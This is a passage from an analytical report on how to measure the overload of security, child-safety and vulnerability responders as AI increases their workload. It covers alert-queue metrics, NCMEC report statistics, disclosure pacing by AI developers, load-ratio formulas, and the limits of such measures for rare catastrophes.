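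Another 40% had switched off a detection rule, or said they might, because they lacked the staff to investigate its alerts. The survey does not separate the two groups. Switching off a rule lowers the alert count, the load ratio and the share of alerts left unread, while any attacks the rule would have caught continue unnoticed.

### Measuring a centre by how long alerts wait

Total time for alert investigation, a measure from 2018, adds the time an alert waits in the queue to the time an analyst spends on it. A security operations centre calculates its normal average for each hour and sets an upper limit. The average rises if a sensor produces too many alerts, a new kind of alert takes longer to examine, or analysts are absent. By comparing the current average with the normal one, managers can see how far the centre is from normal and how long it takes to recover.

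In the Prophet Security survey, alerts waited an average of 55 minutes before an analyst picked them up, and investigation took another 75 minutes, for a total of 130. Extra staff would mainly shorten the wait, while better tools or training could shorten the investigation. The medians are much lower, at 23 and 45 minutes, so a minority of slow responses raises the averages.

The measure's average includes only alerts that analysts investigated, which is a serious weakness when a centre is overloaded. If a centre stops reading the 30 least urgent of every 100 alerts, the other 70 move through the queue faster and the average improves, even though 30 alerts go unread. A centre would therefore also need to report the number and age of its unread alerts.

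A team that clears alerts quickly may also be analyzing them poorly. *Understanding Tradeoffs Between Throughput, Quality, and Cost of Alert Analysis* (Shah, Ganesan and colleagues, 2019) treats speed as one requirement alongside the right mix of expertise and an adequate budget, because the quality of analysis depends on who does it.

More recent research tries to anticipate overload or limit its effects. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026) attributes overload to the timing of alerts, not their content, and forecasts busy periods so that managers can bring in more analysts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reviews methods for prioritizing the most valuable investigations. At least two of these methods, including one designed around limited analyst time, have been tested only in simulations.

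### Incidents that wait for responders

There is much less data on incident backlogs. At the Illinois centre, analysts detected 66% of successful attacks on the day they began, but the investigations that followed took 53 days on average and up to 253. Those durations come from only 28 attacks.

Investigations can take a long time even when the queue is short. The centre suffered 11 successful attacks in about four years. If each investigation lasted 53 days, an average of only 0.4 would have been open at a time, by Little's law. In the November 2021 break-in, the team blocked the server within hours but did not have a copy to examine until 23 December. Part of the reason was that it needed help from other teams, so hiring more analysts might not have shortened the delay.

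Incidents can also slow the alert queue. In Crowley's 2025 survey, about half of respondents said incident response was fully integrated into their SOC, and nearly half used internal staff who respond when needed (respondents could choose both). A serious incident can therefore take people away from alerts just when an attacker is active. A SOC that calculates its capacity on a quiet day will overestimate what it can do during an attack.

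Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, found that the number of incidents handled was the measure security operations centres reported most often, for the tenth year running. Seventy percent of respondents used it, and it was also the main measure for setting budgets. About 150 people answered that part of the survey. Crowley objects that a board cannot tell from a rising count whether the centre is improving or the threats are getting worse, and recommends measures such as the time from detection to containment.

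National teams also publish counts. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre grades incidents in six categories, from attacks on individuals or small firms to a national emergency. Its 2025 annual review reported 429 incidents that needed its support in the year to August 2025, one fewer than the year before, but the number classed as nationally significant rose from 89 to 204. If serious incidents take more work, the centre's load grew considerably. The figures don't include the number of responders or open cases, so outsiders can't use them to calculate a load ratio.

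### Measures for attacks that use AI

*Quantifying AI Impact in Post-Compromise Incident Response* (Abid and Nanda, University of Technology Sydney, 2025) proposes five measures for attacks in which an intruder uses AI after breaking in, and applies them to two invented cases. In the first, an attacker with a stolen password uses a company's AI assistant to write phishing emails. In the second, a former contractor whose access still works uses AI to process a law firm's documents.

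| Measure | What it records | Phishing case | Contractor case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-AI-leverage | Time from break-in to the attacker's first use of AI | 18 minutes | 210 minutes |
| Containment latency | Time from detection to cutting off the attacker's AI access | 65 minutes | 22 minutes |
| AI amplification ratio | Share of the attacker's actions that used AI | 75% | 89% |
| Detection coverage | Share of the attacker's AI activity that the organisation detected and logged | 44% | 50% |
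| Forensic coverage score | Share of the necessary evidence that investigators could retrieve | 30% | 75% |

Time-to-AI-leverage measures the attacker's speed, and containment latency measures the responders' speed. The other three metrics are proportions, and none of the five measures capacity. A team that contains one attack in 22 minutes may need hours if ten arrive together. To measure its capacity, the team would have to record containment latency alongside the number of open incidents and find the number at which containment slows down.

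Containment latency also leaves out the time before detection. In the contractor case, nobody noticed the activity for 18 hours, but the measure records only the final 22 minutes.

The rating scales also need work. Abid and Nanda rate the 22 minutes as "moderate", although their scale calls anything over 20 minutes "poor". They also rate an AI amplification ratio of up to 1 as "good", but the ratio is a share of actions and cannot exceed 1, so even an attack carried out entirely by AI would get the best rating. They acknowledge that the scales rest on judgment and need testing with real data.

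### When attack attempts differ from one another

Large automated attacks usually repeat one technique, so a defence that stops the first attempt normally stops them all. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, considers what would happen if AI made each attempt different. If an attempt has a chance p of getting past each of n defences, and N attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one gets past every defence is

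1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N.

Suppose an organisation has ten defences, each of which fails 43% of the time. One attempt has about a 0.02% chance of getting past all ten. A thousand identical attempts have the same chance, because they all succeed or all fail, but if the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 19%.

Lohn's conclusion is fairly reassuring, because a few more defences can offset a huge rise in attempts. In this example, three extra defences more than offset a tenfold increase. But the formula assumes the defences fail independently. If one stolen administrator password lets an attacker switch off several of them, the organisation has fewer independent defences than it thinks.

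Another of the paper's models covers attackers who learn from failed attempts. With 100,000 attackers, 15 defences that each take about 20 attempts to break, and a 5% chance of detecting each attempt, the chance of any breach is below 5%. If overloaded analysts missed half of the attempts they would otherwise detect, the detection rate would fall to 2.5% and the same formula would predict about 73 breaches. The models assume a fixed detection rate, so their reassuring results depend on detection keeping up with the attacks.

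Varied attacks could make that harder. The automatic system in Illinois blocks attempts that match familiar patterns, and about 97% of the attack attempts it blocked were network scans. People would have to examine attacks that matched no known pattern. But Lohn points out that AI could help defenders investigate more alerts, which would let them use more sensitive detection rules.

### Reports to the CyberTipline

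Outside computer security, one of the largest review queues is the CyberTipline, the US system for reporting suspected online child sexual exploitation, run by the non-profit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). US companies must report suspected abuse they become aware of on their platforms. NCMEC adds its own analysis and makes the reports available to police. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, it received 21.3 million reports in 2025.

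NCMEC was already having difficulty following up on reports before AI-related ones became common. In 2024, The Verge's *Tip line that guards against child sexual abuse images may struggle* reported that a Stanford Internet Observatory study had concluded the tip line needed better technology.

The number of reports linked to generative AI rose from 67,000 in 2024 to 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. More than 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon's AI division, which had scanned AI training data for matches with known abuse material. Amazon said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material, so the 22-fold increase in reports does not measure growth in AI-generated abuse material.

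In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn traces the confusion to a single "Generative AI" checkbox on the reporting form. Companies ticked it for new AI-generated images, for users' requests to an AI tool and for old material in training data. For about six months, journalists and a Senate press release treated the resulting figures as evidence of a flood of AI-generated material.

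Many of Amazon's reports may not have involved abuse material. The company set its scanner to flag doubtful matches, which produced many false positives. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports contained neither the file nor its digital fingerprint, so staff could not check the matches. Amazon said it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that it would not have enough information to make its reports actionable, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*.

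The remaining reports still suggest a real increase. NCMEC's breakdown lists about 330,000 AI-linked reports besides those from Amazon's AI division. About 182,000 of these involved people who possessed AI-generated abuse material or who used, or tried to use, AI to make or alter material. Another 133,000 contained no explanation of how AI was involved. The exact increase is unknown because the 2024 total has no matching breakdown.

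The form exaggerated the number of reports about AI-generated material, but it also led to undercounting of AI-generated files. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while companies had marked only about 11,000.

New legal duties can cause similar jumps. Reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323% in 2025, and NCMEC links much of the rise to a 2024 law that required companies to report it. The increase gave investigators more work, but it doesn't show how much trafficking itself grew, because companies had not had to report these cases before.

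### What investigators can handle

Software removes much of the repetition before anyone looks at a report. Only 38% of the images and videos that companies submitted in 2025 were unique, and NCMEC's system recognises files that staff have already labelled. Staff and automatic alerts flagged over 53,000 reports for the police to handle first, because the case was urgent or a child was in immediate danger. That is one report in 400, or about 145 a day.

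Police receive far more reports than just the urgent ones. NCMEC linked 1.9 million reports to individual US states. *A Thousand-to-One*, by the campaign group against child exploitation Our Rescue, says 61 specialist task forces investigate these crimes nationwide and many investigators are stretched. If the task forces shared the reports equally, each would receive about 31,000 a year. Washington's task force, which Seattle police lead, received more than 20,000 in 2025, according to Hoodline's *Seattle Cops Drowning In 20,000 Online Child-Exploitation Tips* (2026).

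Suppose a task force receives 31,000 reports and spends half an hour screening each one. That takes 15,500 hours, or a year's full-time work for about nine people, before anyone applies for a search warrant or examines a seized phone. Calculating a real load ratio would require the actual screening time, the number of investigators and the hours they spend on cases that are already open. NCMEC's annual report contains none of these figures.

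NCMEC's published totals would also need to be used with care. NCMEC says it referred more than 18.8 million reports to police as having enough information to act on, and classed another 4.5 million as informational. These add up to 2 million more than the number of reports it received, and NCMEC doesn't explain the difference in its annual report.

Amazon's million reports probably increased investigators' work much less than they increased the total number of reports, because they contained nothing the police could pursue, but NCMEC's systems still had to process them. Amazon had also given NCMEC financial support, which it says helped NCMEC improve those systems and its triage in 2025.

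In early 2026, NCMEC noticed that reports from Amazon's AI division had improved and were leading to more referrals that police could act on. Each useful report may take longer to handle than an empty one, as with the better bug reports that curl receives. If Amazon now sends fewer but better reports, the number of reports could fall while the police have more to investigate.

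## How to build a measure of overload

Most of the effort in building a measure of overload goes into finding out how much work a team can do well, since incoming work is usually easy to count.

### From a queue to a load ratio

The measure should cover one queue at a time, since easing one can overload the next. An essay for the security company Luta Security, by someone who co-wrote an international standard for handling flaws (ISO 30111), describes separate bottlenecks in creating patches and in installing them.

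The next choice is the unit of work. Hours of work are a better unit than number of reports, because a credible report can take many times as long to handle as a false one. A team can time a random sample of items from start to finish, including any later rework, and calculate separate average times for serious and minor items.

Suppose an agency that confirms flaw reports receives 100 a week, and the reports in its sample took seven hours each on average. Then about 700 hours of work arrive every week. The agency has 40 analysts, who each have 25 hours a week for reports after leave, meetings, training and other duties, so 1,000 hours are available and the load ratio is 0.70. If the agency had assumed that analysts spend a full 40 hours a week on reports, it would have calculated a misleading 0.44.

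The agency also has to define proper handling of a report. It might have second analysts re-check a sample of reports and set a limit of 5% on the share of cases in which they find a wrong decision. They should compare decisions, such as whether to fix a flaw this week, rather than details, because specialists often disagree on the details, as the inspector general's scoring test showed.

### Five indicators

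A low load ratio can coexist with late or careless work, so the agency needs four other indicators beside it.

| Indicator | Formula | What it can catch that the others miss |
|---|---|---|
| Load ratio | Hours of work arriving per week / hours available per week | A growing problem, before anything is late |
| Past-deadline share | Serious items not finished by their deadline / all serious items whose deadline fell in the period | Poor triage in a team with enough total capacity |
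| Age of the oldest serious item | Today's date − date of arrival | A single forgotten case |
| Drain time | Hours of work in the backlog / (hours available − hours arriving per week) | An old backlog that the team is clearing too slowly |
| Error rate | Wrong decisions / decisions re-checked | Speed gained by rushing |

The error rate is the easiest measure to neglect, but the others are poor substitutes for it. If the agency's analysts halved their time per report, the load ratio would fall to 0.35, and the drain time and past-deadline share would probably improve too. Only the re-checks would show that the analysts were missing real flaws. The re-checked samples have to be fairly large, because if 5% of decisions are wrong, a sample of 50 will contain no errors about 8% of the time.

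Drain time is most informative when the load ratio is just below 1. The agency would need about seven weeks to clear a 2,000-hour backlog at a ratio of 0.70, but 40 weeks at 0.95.

The past-deadline share depends heavily on the deadline a team uses. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, plus 14 days of grace if a patch was nearly ready. Project Zero (2019) counted 1,927 flaws under these rules since February 2015. Vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 in the grace period, so 60, or 3.1%, became public without a patch. Without the grace period, the share past the deadline would have been 15.5%. A team that can move its own deadlines can therefore improve this indicator without working faster.

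A simple calculation can expose some other ways of making the figures look better. *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* models the backlog at the end of a period as the backlog at the start, plus arrivals, minus the items the team dealt with. If the recorded backlog is smaller than this calculation gives, items have left in some other way, as they did when NIST moved about 29,000 records to "Not Scheduled" overnight.

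### Splitting a change in load into its causes

When the load ratio changes, the agency can separate the causes with one formula:

new load ratio = old load ratio × change in arrivals × change in work per item / change in capacity.

Each change is a multiple, so 2 means a doubling and 1 means no change. Suppose arrivals at the agency double, work per report rises by 20%, and the agency increases its capacity by 60%. The load ratio becomes 0.70 × 2 × 1.2 / 1.6 = 1.05. If instead arrivals and work per report stay the same but half the staff leave, the ratio becomes 0.70 / 0.5 = 1.40.

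| | Before | Arrivals double | Half the staff leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports per week | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Hours per report | 7 | 8.4 | 7 |
| Hours available per week | 1,000 | 1,600 | 500 |
| Load ratio | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1.40 |
| Change in the count of reports | – | +100% | None |
| Growth of the backlog, in reports per week | 0 | About 10 | About 29 |

The backlog grows three times as fast in the second case, when the staff leave, as in the first. But someone watching only the number of reports would see an emergency in the first case and nothing unusual in the second. The start of the NVD's backlog in 2024 resembled the second case.

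The formula also helps in choosing a remedy. If work per report had not risen in the first case, the ratio would have been 0.875, so the agency could have handled twice as many reports of the old kind. The agency might gain more by asking senders for shorter, better-tested reports than by hiring.

Capacity has to be measured in hours. If it is measured in reports, it already falls when reports become harder, and the 20% increase in work per report would count twice. The number of points each cause added to the ratio is misleading, because it depends on the order in which we apply the causes. The extra work per report adds 0.14 if we apply it before the doubling of arrivals and 0.28 if we apply it afterwards. The multiples don't depend on the order, so the agency should publish those instead.

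### Estimating capacity before a crisis

Past records are the easiest place to start when estimating a team's capacity. The number of items the team finished in a week shows its capacity only if work was always waiting, so the agency should look at the team's busiest weeks. It should also avoid averaging over periods with different staffing.

If the team has never been busy enough to reveal its limit, it can run a load test. The agency could mix old reports with known answers into the queue without telling analysts which ones, and add more every two weeks. Suppose analysts make errors in 2% of cases at 100 reports a week, 3% at 120 and 9% at 140. If the error limit is 5%, the highest load the agency has shown it can handle is 120 reports a week, although dividing 1,000 hours by seven hours per report suggested 143. At the usual 100 reports a week, its load ratio would be 0.83 instead of 0.70.

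The test would have to stop if it began to delay work on real, serious reports. It should also last long enough for the effects of overtime to appear. Analysts can work unusually hard for a fortnight, so a one-week test might be a poor guide to how much they can handle in a surge that lasts all summer.

Exercises work better for rare emergencies. Managers could announce an imaginary critical flaw in a common software library and ask staff to find every affected system, test a harmless update and install it. They would time each step and then repeat the exercise at night, or with two flaws at once. Exercises also reveal delays that don't depend on the number of analysts, such as waiting for an approval or for another department to copy a server that only it can copy.

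Such tests may matter most for critical infrastructure, where they are also hardest to run. Thapa and colleagues list continuous operation and limited testing windows among the constraints on these systems. A water company can't restart its control systems just to see how fast it can patch them, so it may have to test on a replica, which leaves out some of the difficulty of patching the live system.

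### Why a national average can mislead

Suppose a country has 100 patching teams that can each handle 100 flaws a month. Ninety teams receive 60 flaws each a month, and ten receive 200 each. The national load ratio is 0.74, well below 1, but the ten overloaded teams together fall behind by 1,000 flaws every month. The spare capacity of the other 90 helps only if they can work on the same systems.

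A national report would be more useful if it gave the share of teams with a load ratio above 1 (10% here) and the share of flaws that arrive at those teams (27%). If one of those teams runs hospitals or a power grid, the report should list its ratio separately.

Early results in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) show how much responders can differ. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning product for companies, its customers used Claude to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code. Open-source maintainers had by then patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The two figures cover different kinds of flaw and different periods, so they don't measure relative speed. However, Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a slower process of coordinated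 disclosure.

### What a warning should trigger

A warning is useful only if it comes early enough to act on. Suppose serious reports start to miss their deadlines once the agency's backlog reaches 800 hours. When arrivals double, the backlog grows by 80 hours a week and reaches that limit in ten weeks. When half the staff leave, it grows by 200 hours a week and reaches the limit in four. If borrowed analysts need six weeks to start, the agency has four weeks to decide whether to request them in the first case, but in the second they would start too late even if it requested them immediately.

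The agency could therefore set two levels. At the lower level, where its own tests show delays or errors beginning to rise, it would prepare by signing contracts and training people. At the higher level, it would act without further debate. The agency should set the lower level cautiously, because hospital alerts tied to imminent collapse probably came too late for some patients.

The agency's next step should depend on the cause of the overload. Borrowed staff who know the work can replace people who have left. Organisations that can't afford contractors could agree in advance to lend each other analysts. Stricter triage takes effect sooner, but the agency should keep counting the reports it sets aside, because the flaws they describe still exist.

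If responders are overloaded because more work is arriving, the people who find flaws can send fewer reports at a time or wait longer before publishing the details. The developer of an AI model that would create many more reports, or help attackers, can also release it more slowly. Both measures put part of the responsibility for overload on those who create the work, but slower reporting leaves flaws unfixed for longer, and a slower release keeps a useful tool from defenders.

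### How AI developers pace their reports

Under its rules for reporting flaws, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic aims to "pace our submissions to what maintainers can actually absorb". Before sending many findings to one project, it tries to agree on a pace that the project can sustain. Flaws that attackers are already using are exempt. By May 2026, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Serious flaws found by its Mythos Preview model took two weeks to patch on average.

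At the same time, Anthropic is giving maintainers less time to deal with reported flaws before it publishes them. From January 2027 it will normally publish serious flaws after 30 days and others after 45, instead of 90 for both. Anthropic says it is making the change because other AI models are increasingly likely to find the same flaws (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). It acknowledges that this may put more pressure on maintainers. It offers suggested patches, and its policy allows a 14-day extension for maintainers making progress.

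The effect of a disclosure deadline depends on how quickly flaws are reported. Suppose a project can fix one flaw a day and a company has found 70. If the company reports them all at once with a 90-day deadline, the maintainers finish in time. With a 30-day deadline, 40 flaws become public before they are fixed. If the company instead reports seven a week, the maintainers can meet every deadline, but the last seven flaws stay unreported for nine weeks. The code is no safer during those weeks, because part of the backlog has only moved from the maintainers to the company, where a measure of the maintainers' load would miss it.

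Anthropic's public dashboard partly shows a backlog of this kind. The 37,966 findings that VulnCheck attributed to Project Glasswing are candidates, and by 2 November 2026 Anthropic had reported only 5,087 flaws to maintainers. Of those reports, 1,862 came after outside security firms had confirmed the flaws, and the other 3,225 went out without the same outside check. The firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009. Some of the confirmed flaws that went unreported were already known, and others were waiting because Anthropic and its reviewers lacked the capacity to report them.

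The dashboard also gives a rough idea of the maintainers' queue. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May, according to Luta Security, and 5,087 by 2 November, an increase of about 3,500. Known patches rose by at most 554 in that time, from at least 75 to 629, so reports arrived at least six times as fast as known patches. This is not a load ratio, because Anthropic misses some patches and maintainers may have chosen not to fix minor flaws. The reports went to 680 projects, an average of 7.5 each, but the average doesn't show which projects were overwhelmed.

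OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) takes a different approach. It requires a security engineer to review each AI-generated report before it goes out, and sets no strict date for publication. It has no rule about how many reports a project can handle, so a small team could receive many valid reports at once, though with less pressure to fix them by a certain day. In a later programme, Patch the Planet, OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits have experts validate findings and help develop and test patches, which reduces the work each report creates.

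### Limits on models that find flaws

AI developers have also restricted access to their most capable models for cybersecurity. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations in April 2026. In June it added about 150 more, many of them operators of critical infrastructure (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Google launched a cybersecurity model for trusted defenders in September (The Hacker News, *Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI Unveil Cyber AI Models, Safeguards, and Access Programs*, 2026). In November, Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026) reported that OpenAI had first given GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers because of concern about misuse.

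One purpose of such limits is to give defenders a head start. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a limited time to strengthen protections before advanced attack tools become widespread. But the head start also creates work. In Project Glasswing's first month, partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and several said they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. If they can't fix the flaws as quickly, many will go unfixed for much of the window. Anthropic said in June that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them.

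Anthropic's stated conditions for wider release concern its own safeguards. In May and June it said it would make models like Mythos generally available once its safeguards were strong enough to prevent misuse. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in late November the company delayed a newer model by six weeks to improve its protections against misuse and unauthorised actions, and may delay it further. A model could meet such conditions and still produce more valid reports than maintainers can handle.

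A release condition based on capacity could use the formula for changes in load. Suppose the maintainers of important projects have a load ratio of 0.60, and the developer wants to keep it below 0.90. The developer expects the new model to increase the work per report by 20%, but also to raise maintainers' capacity by 30% by helping with fixes. The number of reports can then grow by a factor of 0.90 × 1.3 / (0.60 × 1.2), or about 1.6. If the developer expects reports to triple, it could release the model to fewer users at first and add more as capacity grows. Because the forecast would be uncertain, the developer would have to check the maintainers' actual load after each stage.

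### Whether the weakest responder would set the pace

One objection is that everyone would have to wait for the slowest responder. A vendor could gain more time by understaffing its security team, while attackers kept finding the same flaws. Project Zero has long used fixed deadlines to prevent this. It publishes a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. The limit will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows exceptions to prevent widespread harm, but the team has granted only five in 12 years.

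Even this policy takes some account of capacity. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) explains that Project Zero is shortening the deadline in stages because vendors need time to improve their processes. Vendors warned that a sudden cut would push them to fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more severe ones, and would expose unfixed flaws to attackers. Some vendors might decide they could never meet the deadline and stop trying. The dates are fixed in advance, however, so a vendor can't postpone them by falling behind.

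Fixed deadlines also save work for the people who send reports. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and Silvanovich writes that parts of the old policy that required negotiation were becoming unmanageable. Agreeing on a pace with hundreds of projects would take time that researchers could spend confirming flaws.

For flaw reports, the objection has a fairly good answer. Anthropic agrees on a pace with each project separately, so a slow project delays only its own reports. A time limit would stop any project from delaying forever, and flaws that attackers are already exploiting can be reported first. The right limit depends on who is responding. A large software company can react to a deadline by hiring people, but a volunteer with a full-time job often can't, and publishing the flaw at the deadline would mostly harm the software's users.

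The objection is stronger for model releases, because one decision affects every responder. Some teams will always be overloaded, and most of the Apache tickets in Stucke's data were in queues with a load ratio of at least 1. Requiring every team to be below 1 would block a release indefinitely. A developer could instead choose a group of critical responders in advance, require that most of them finish serious items on time, and set a maximum delay.

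The maximum should be short, because other developers will catch up. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months. After that, holding back one model would do little to reduce the number of reports, but would deny defenders a tool for writing fixes.

The delay would also achieve more if developers used it to strengthen the weakest responders. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its cybersecurity tools for defenders with few resources, including water systems, community banks and open-source maintainers, and aims for them to use it within six months. Their load ratios will rise if the tools mainly help them find more flaws, and will fall only if the tools save more time on checking and fixing than the extra findings take up.

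## What a measure of overload cannot see

A load ratio covers only the work that reaches a responder. Some dangers create that work too late or not at all. People can also change the ratio without making anyone safer.

### Rare catastrophes

Suppose someone uses AI to engineer a pathogen and secretly infects 100 people at an airport. The total number of infections doubles every three days, and one infected person in five needs a hospital bed 12 days after catching the disease. When the first 20 patients reach hospital, 1,600 people have caught it, and another 300 of them will need beds. A city with 1,000 free beds would still report plenty of spare capacity, and its load ratio on the day before the release would not have reflected the danger at all.

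Records of past events are a poor guide too. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) examines 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000, but a few enormous epidemics raised the average to 4.9 million. Such data are *fat-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an extreme event falls only slowly as its size increases. For very large epidemics, the chance of at least x deaths is roughly proportional to x^(−1/ξ), with ξ estimated at 1.62, so an epidemic at least ten times as deadly is about a quarter as likely.

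When ξ is 1 or more, the formula has no finite average, so the average death toll of past epidemics can jump whenever a larger one occurs. But an epidemic cannot kill more people than are alive, so Cirillo and Taleb put the data on a scale that moves this limit to infinity, fitted the formula there and converted the result back. Their corrected average was 7 million, about 40% above the raw one. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) applies the method to deaths in war. In one version of that analysis, the corrected average was 1.6 to 7.5 times the raw one, depending on the smallest conflict included.

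Losses from AI may follow a similar pattern. SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* says that the damage per cyberattack is probably fat-tailed and that extreme events are hard to estimate by intuition. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), on insurance for AI agents, suggests that incidents per unit of use are falling while the largest possible loss from one incident is rising. If so, responders could have less to do each year while the danger grew.

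More data would not necessarily help, because most attackers want money, so they choose targets that pay. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) shows how this affects estimates of the worst losses. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance each year that someone who wants destruction causes $100 billion of damage to a shared financial system, and losses in all other years stay below $10 billion. The average loss in the worst 0.5% of years is then $100 billion, whatever the profit-seeking attackers do. But those attackers cause nearly all the incidents that responders handle, so we can learn almost nothing about the worst case from the responders' workload.

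Defenders of an overload measure could reply that responders don't have to wait for a catastrophe to test their capacity. The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program already asks insurers to estimate losses from attacks that have never happened. One 2024 scenario was a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar process for advanced AI, in which one group writes detailed scenarios and insurance underwriters independently estimate their likelihood and cost. Repeating the process would gradually add events that nobody had imagined.

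Hospitals and security teams could calculate their load ratio in each scenario without estimating how likely it is. If the airport outbreak eventually sent 20,000 people to hospital at once, the city would have 20 patients for each free bed. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for assessing AI systems, takes a similar approach to extreme losses. It allows statistical estimates only where there is a defensible distribution of losses, and otherwise calls for stress scenarios.

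Stress tests help with preparation because they can show where the response to an attack would fail. They don't show whether a new AI model has made an attack more likely, and extra hospital beds may not save the first victims. Overload is therefore a poor main measure for rare catastrophes.

### Harm that nobody has noticed

A silent intrusion creates no work for the incident team until someone discovers it. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that in 2025 the median intrusion investigated by Mandiant, Google Cloud's incident response business, went undetected for 14 days, but in espionage cases the median was 122 days. If a company suffered three intrusions a year and each lasted 122 days, it would have one active intruder at any time on average, even if its incident queue was usually empty.

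BRICKSTORM is malicious software that attackers hide on network devices, many of which cannot run ordinary security tools. Intrusions that used it went undetected for 393 days on average, according to Google Cloud. Many victims had deleted their older logs by the time the intrusion was discovered, so investigators often could not tell how the attackers had got in.

The patching queue can also start too late. Kutscher estimates that in 2025 attackers began exploiting flaws an average of seven days before a patch was available. A team that counts its work from the release of a patch would have no record of that week.

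Event counts also miss undetected harm. Overload at least indicates when analysts are likely to overlook an alert, but many silent intrusions never raise one. Some precautions would also probably make a company safer but raise its load ratio. For example, Kutscher advises companies to keep logs for longer and to treat routine malware alerts as possible signs of a larger attack.

Companies could partly correct for this by publishing how they learned of each intrusion. If outsiders discover a large share of a company's intrusions, its own queue is probably incomplete. In 52% of Mandiant's 2025 cases, the organisation found the first evidence itself, up from 43% a year earlier. Such figures still leave out intrusions that nobody has found.

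### Harms with no responder

A translator's income might fall by 10% a year as clients switch to AI. No agency is responsible for taking reports of each lost client. The translator may eventually claim unemployment benefit, which would add to an office's workload, but only years after the harm began, and the claim might not mention AI. Event-based methods also have trouble with this kind of harm, and Murray and colleagues give labour market disruption as an example of what their own method may not cover.

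A government could create a responder, such as an ombudsman for complaints about AI. The length of its queue would depend on how many people knew about the office and thought a complaint worthwhile. Many victims would also have nothing specific to report. For example, a job applicant rejected by a biased AI system may never learn that AI made the decision.

Creating an office could still help the people who contact it. But wage statistics or regular surveys would measure harm that spreads slowly through a population much better than the office's workload would.

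### A full queue can be safe and an empty one dangerous

Most flaws in a patching queue will never lead to an attack. A company with 5,000 open flaws may be fairly safe if none of them gives an attacker a way in, but its load ratio would look worse than that of a company with a single open flaw that criminals are already using to steal its data.

The best reply is to calculate a separate load ratio for serious items and report the age of the oldest one. That would distinguish the two companies as long as staff had correctly identified the serious items. But staff can miss them. For two years, nobody recognised that the bugs underlying the PHP flaws were dangerous.

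The size of the ordinary backlog matters more when a team's triage is unreliable, because dangerous flaws mislabeled as ordinary have to wait in it. Suppose a team closes 500 ordinary flaws a month in order of arrival. If 5,000 are already waiting, a mislabeled flaw will wait ten months, compared with about three days if 50 are waiting.

So the reply works only for a team that regularly checks its triage decisions, because without those checks neither a short queue nor a low ratio for serious items is good evidence of safety.

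### When the office is the problem

The backlog at the US vulnerability database began mainly because a contract ran out. A load ratio would have risen sharply even though the flaws were no more dangerous than before. Someone trying to measure AI risk could reasonably object that the ratio measured bad administration instead.

Disaster planners have long included response capacity in their definitions of disaster and disaster risk. A glossary from the Asian Disaster Reduction Center defines a disaster as a serious disruption whose losses exceed a community's ability to cope using its own resources. *Disaster risk*, from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, defines risk as a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity. By that definition, a city that dismisses half its ambulance crews increases its disaster risk, even though earthquakes are no more likely.

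A measure of overload does not show whether AI created too much work or responders had too few staff. Whether this is a fault depends on the decision the measure is used for. Patients in a hospital that runs unpatched software are at risk whether the patch is late because AI found too many flaws or because a manager left jobs vacant, and a minister responsible for protecting them needs to know. But a regulator deciding whether to restrict an AI model needs to know how much of the overload the model caused. Otherwise a government could cut an agency's staff and then present the backlog as evidence against AI.

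INFORM, a humanitarian risk index covering 191 countries, identifies countries at risk of crises that would overwhelm their national response capacity, but it treats hazards and exposure, vulnerability, and lack of coping capacity as three separate dimensions. Agencies could similarly publish the separate causes of each change in their load ratio.

That would answer most of the objection, but it would not always settle who was to blame. Suppose an agency starts with a load ratio of 0.40. Staff cuts alone would raise it to 0.70, and a doubling of AI-generated reports alone would raise it to 0.80. Together they raise it to 1.40, and the backlog starts to grow. Neither change alone would have overloaded the agency, so the agency and the developers of the AI tools could each blame the other.

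### Improving the figure without reducing the danger

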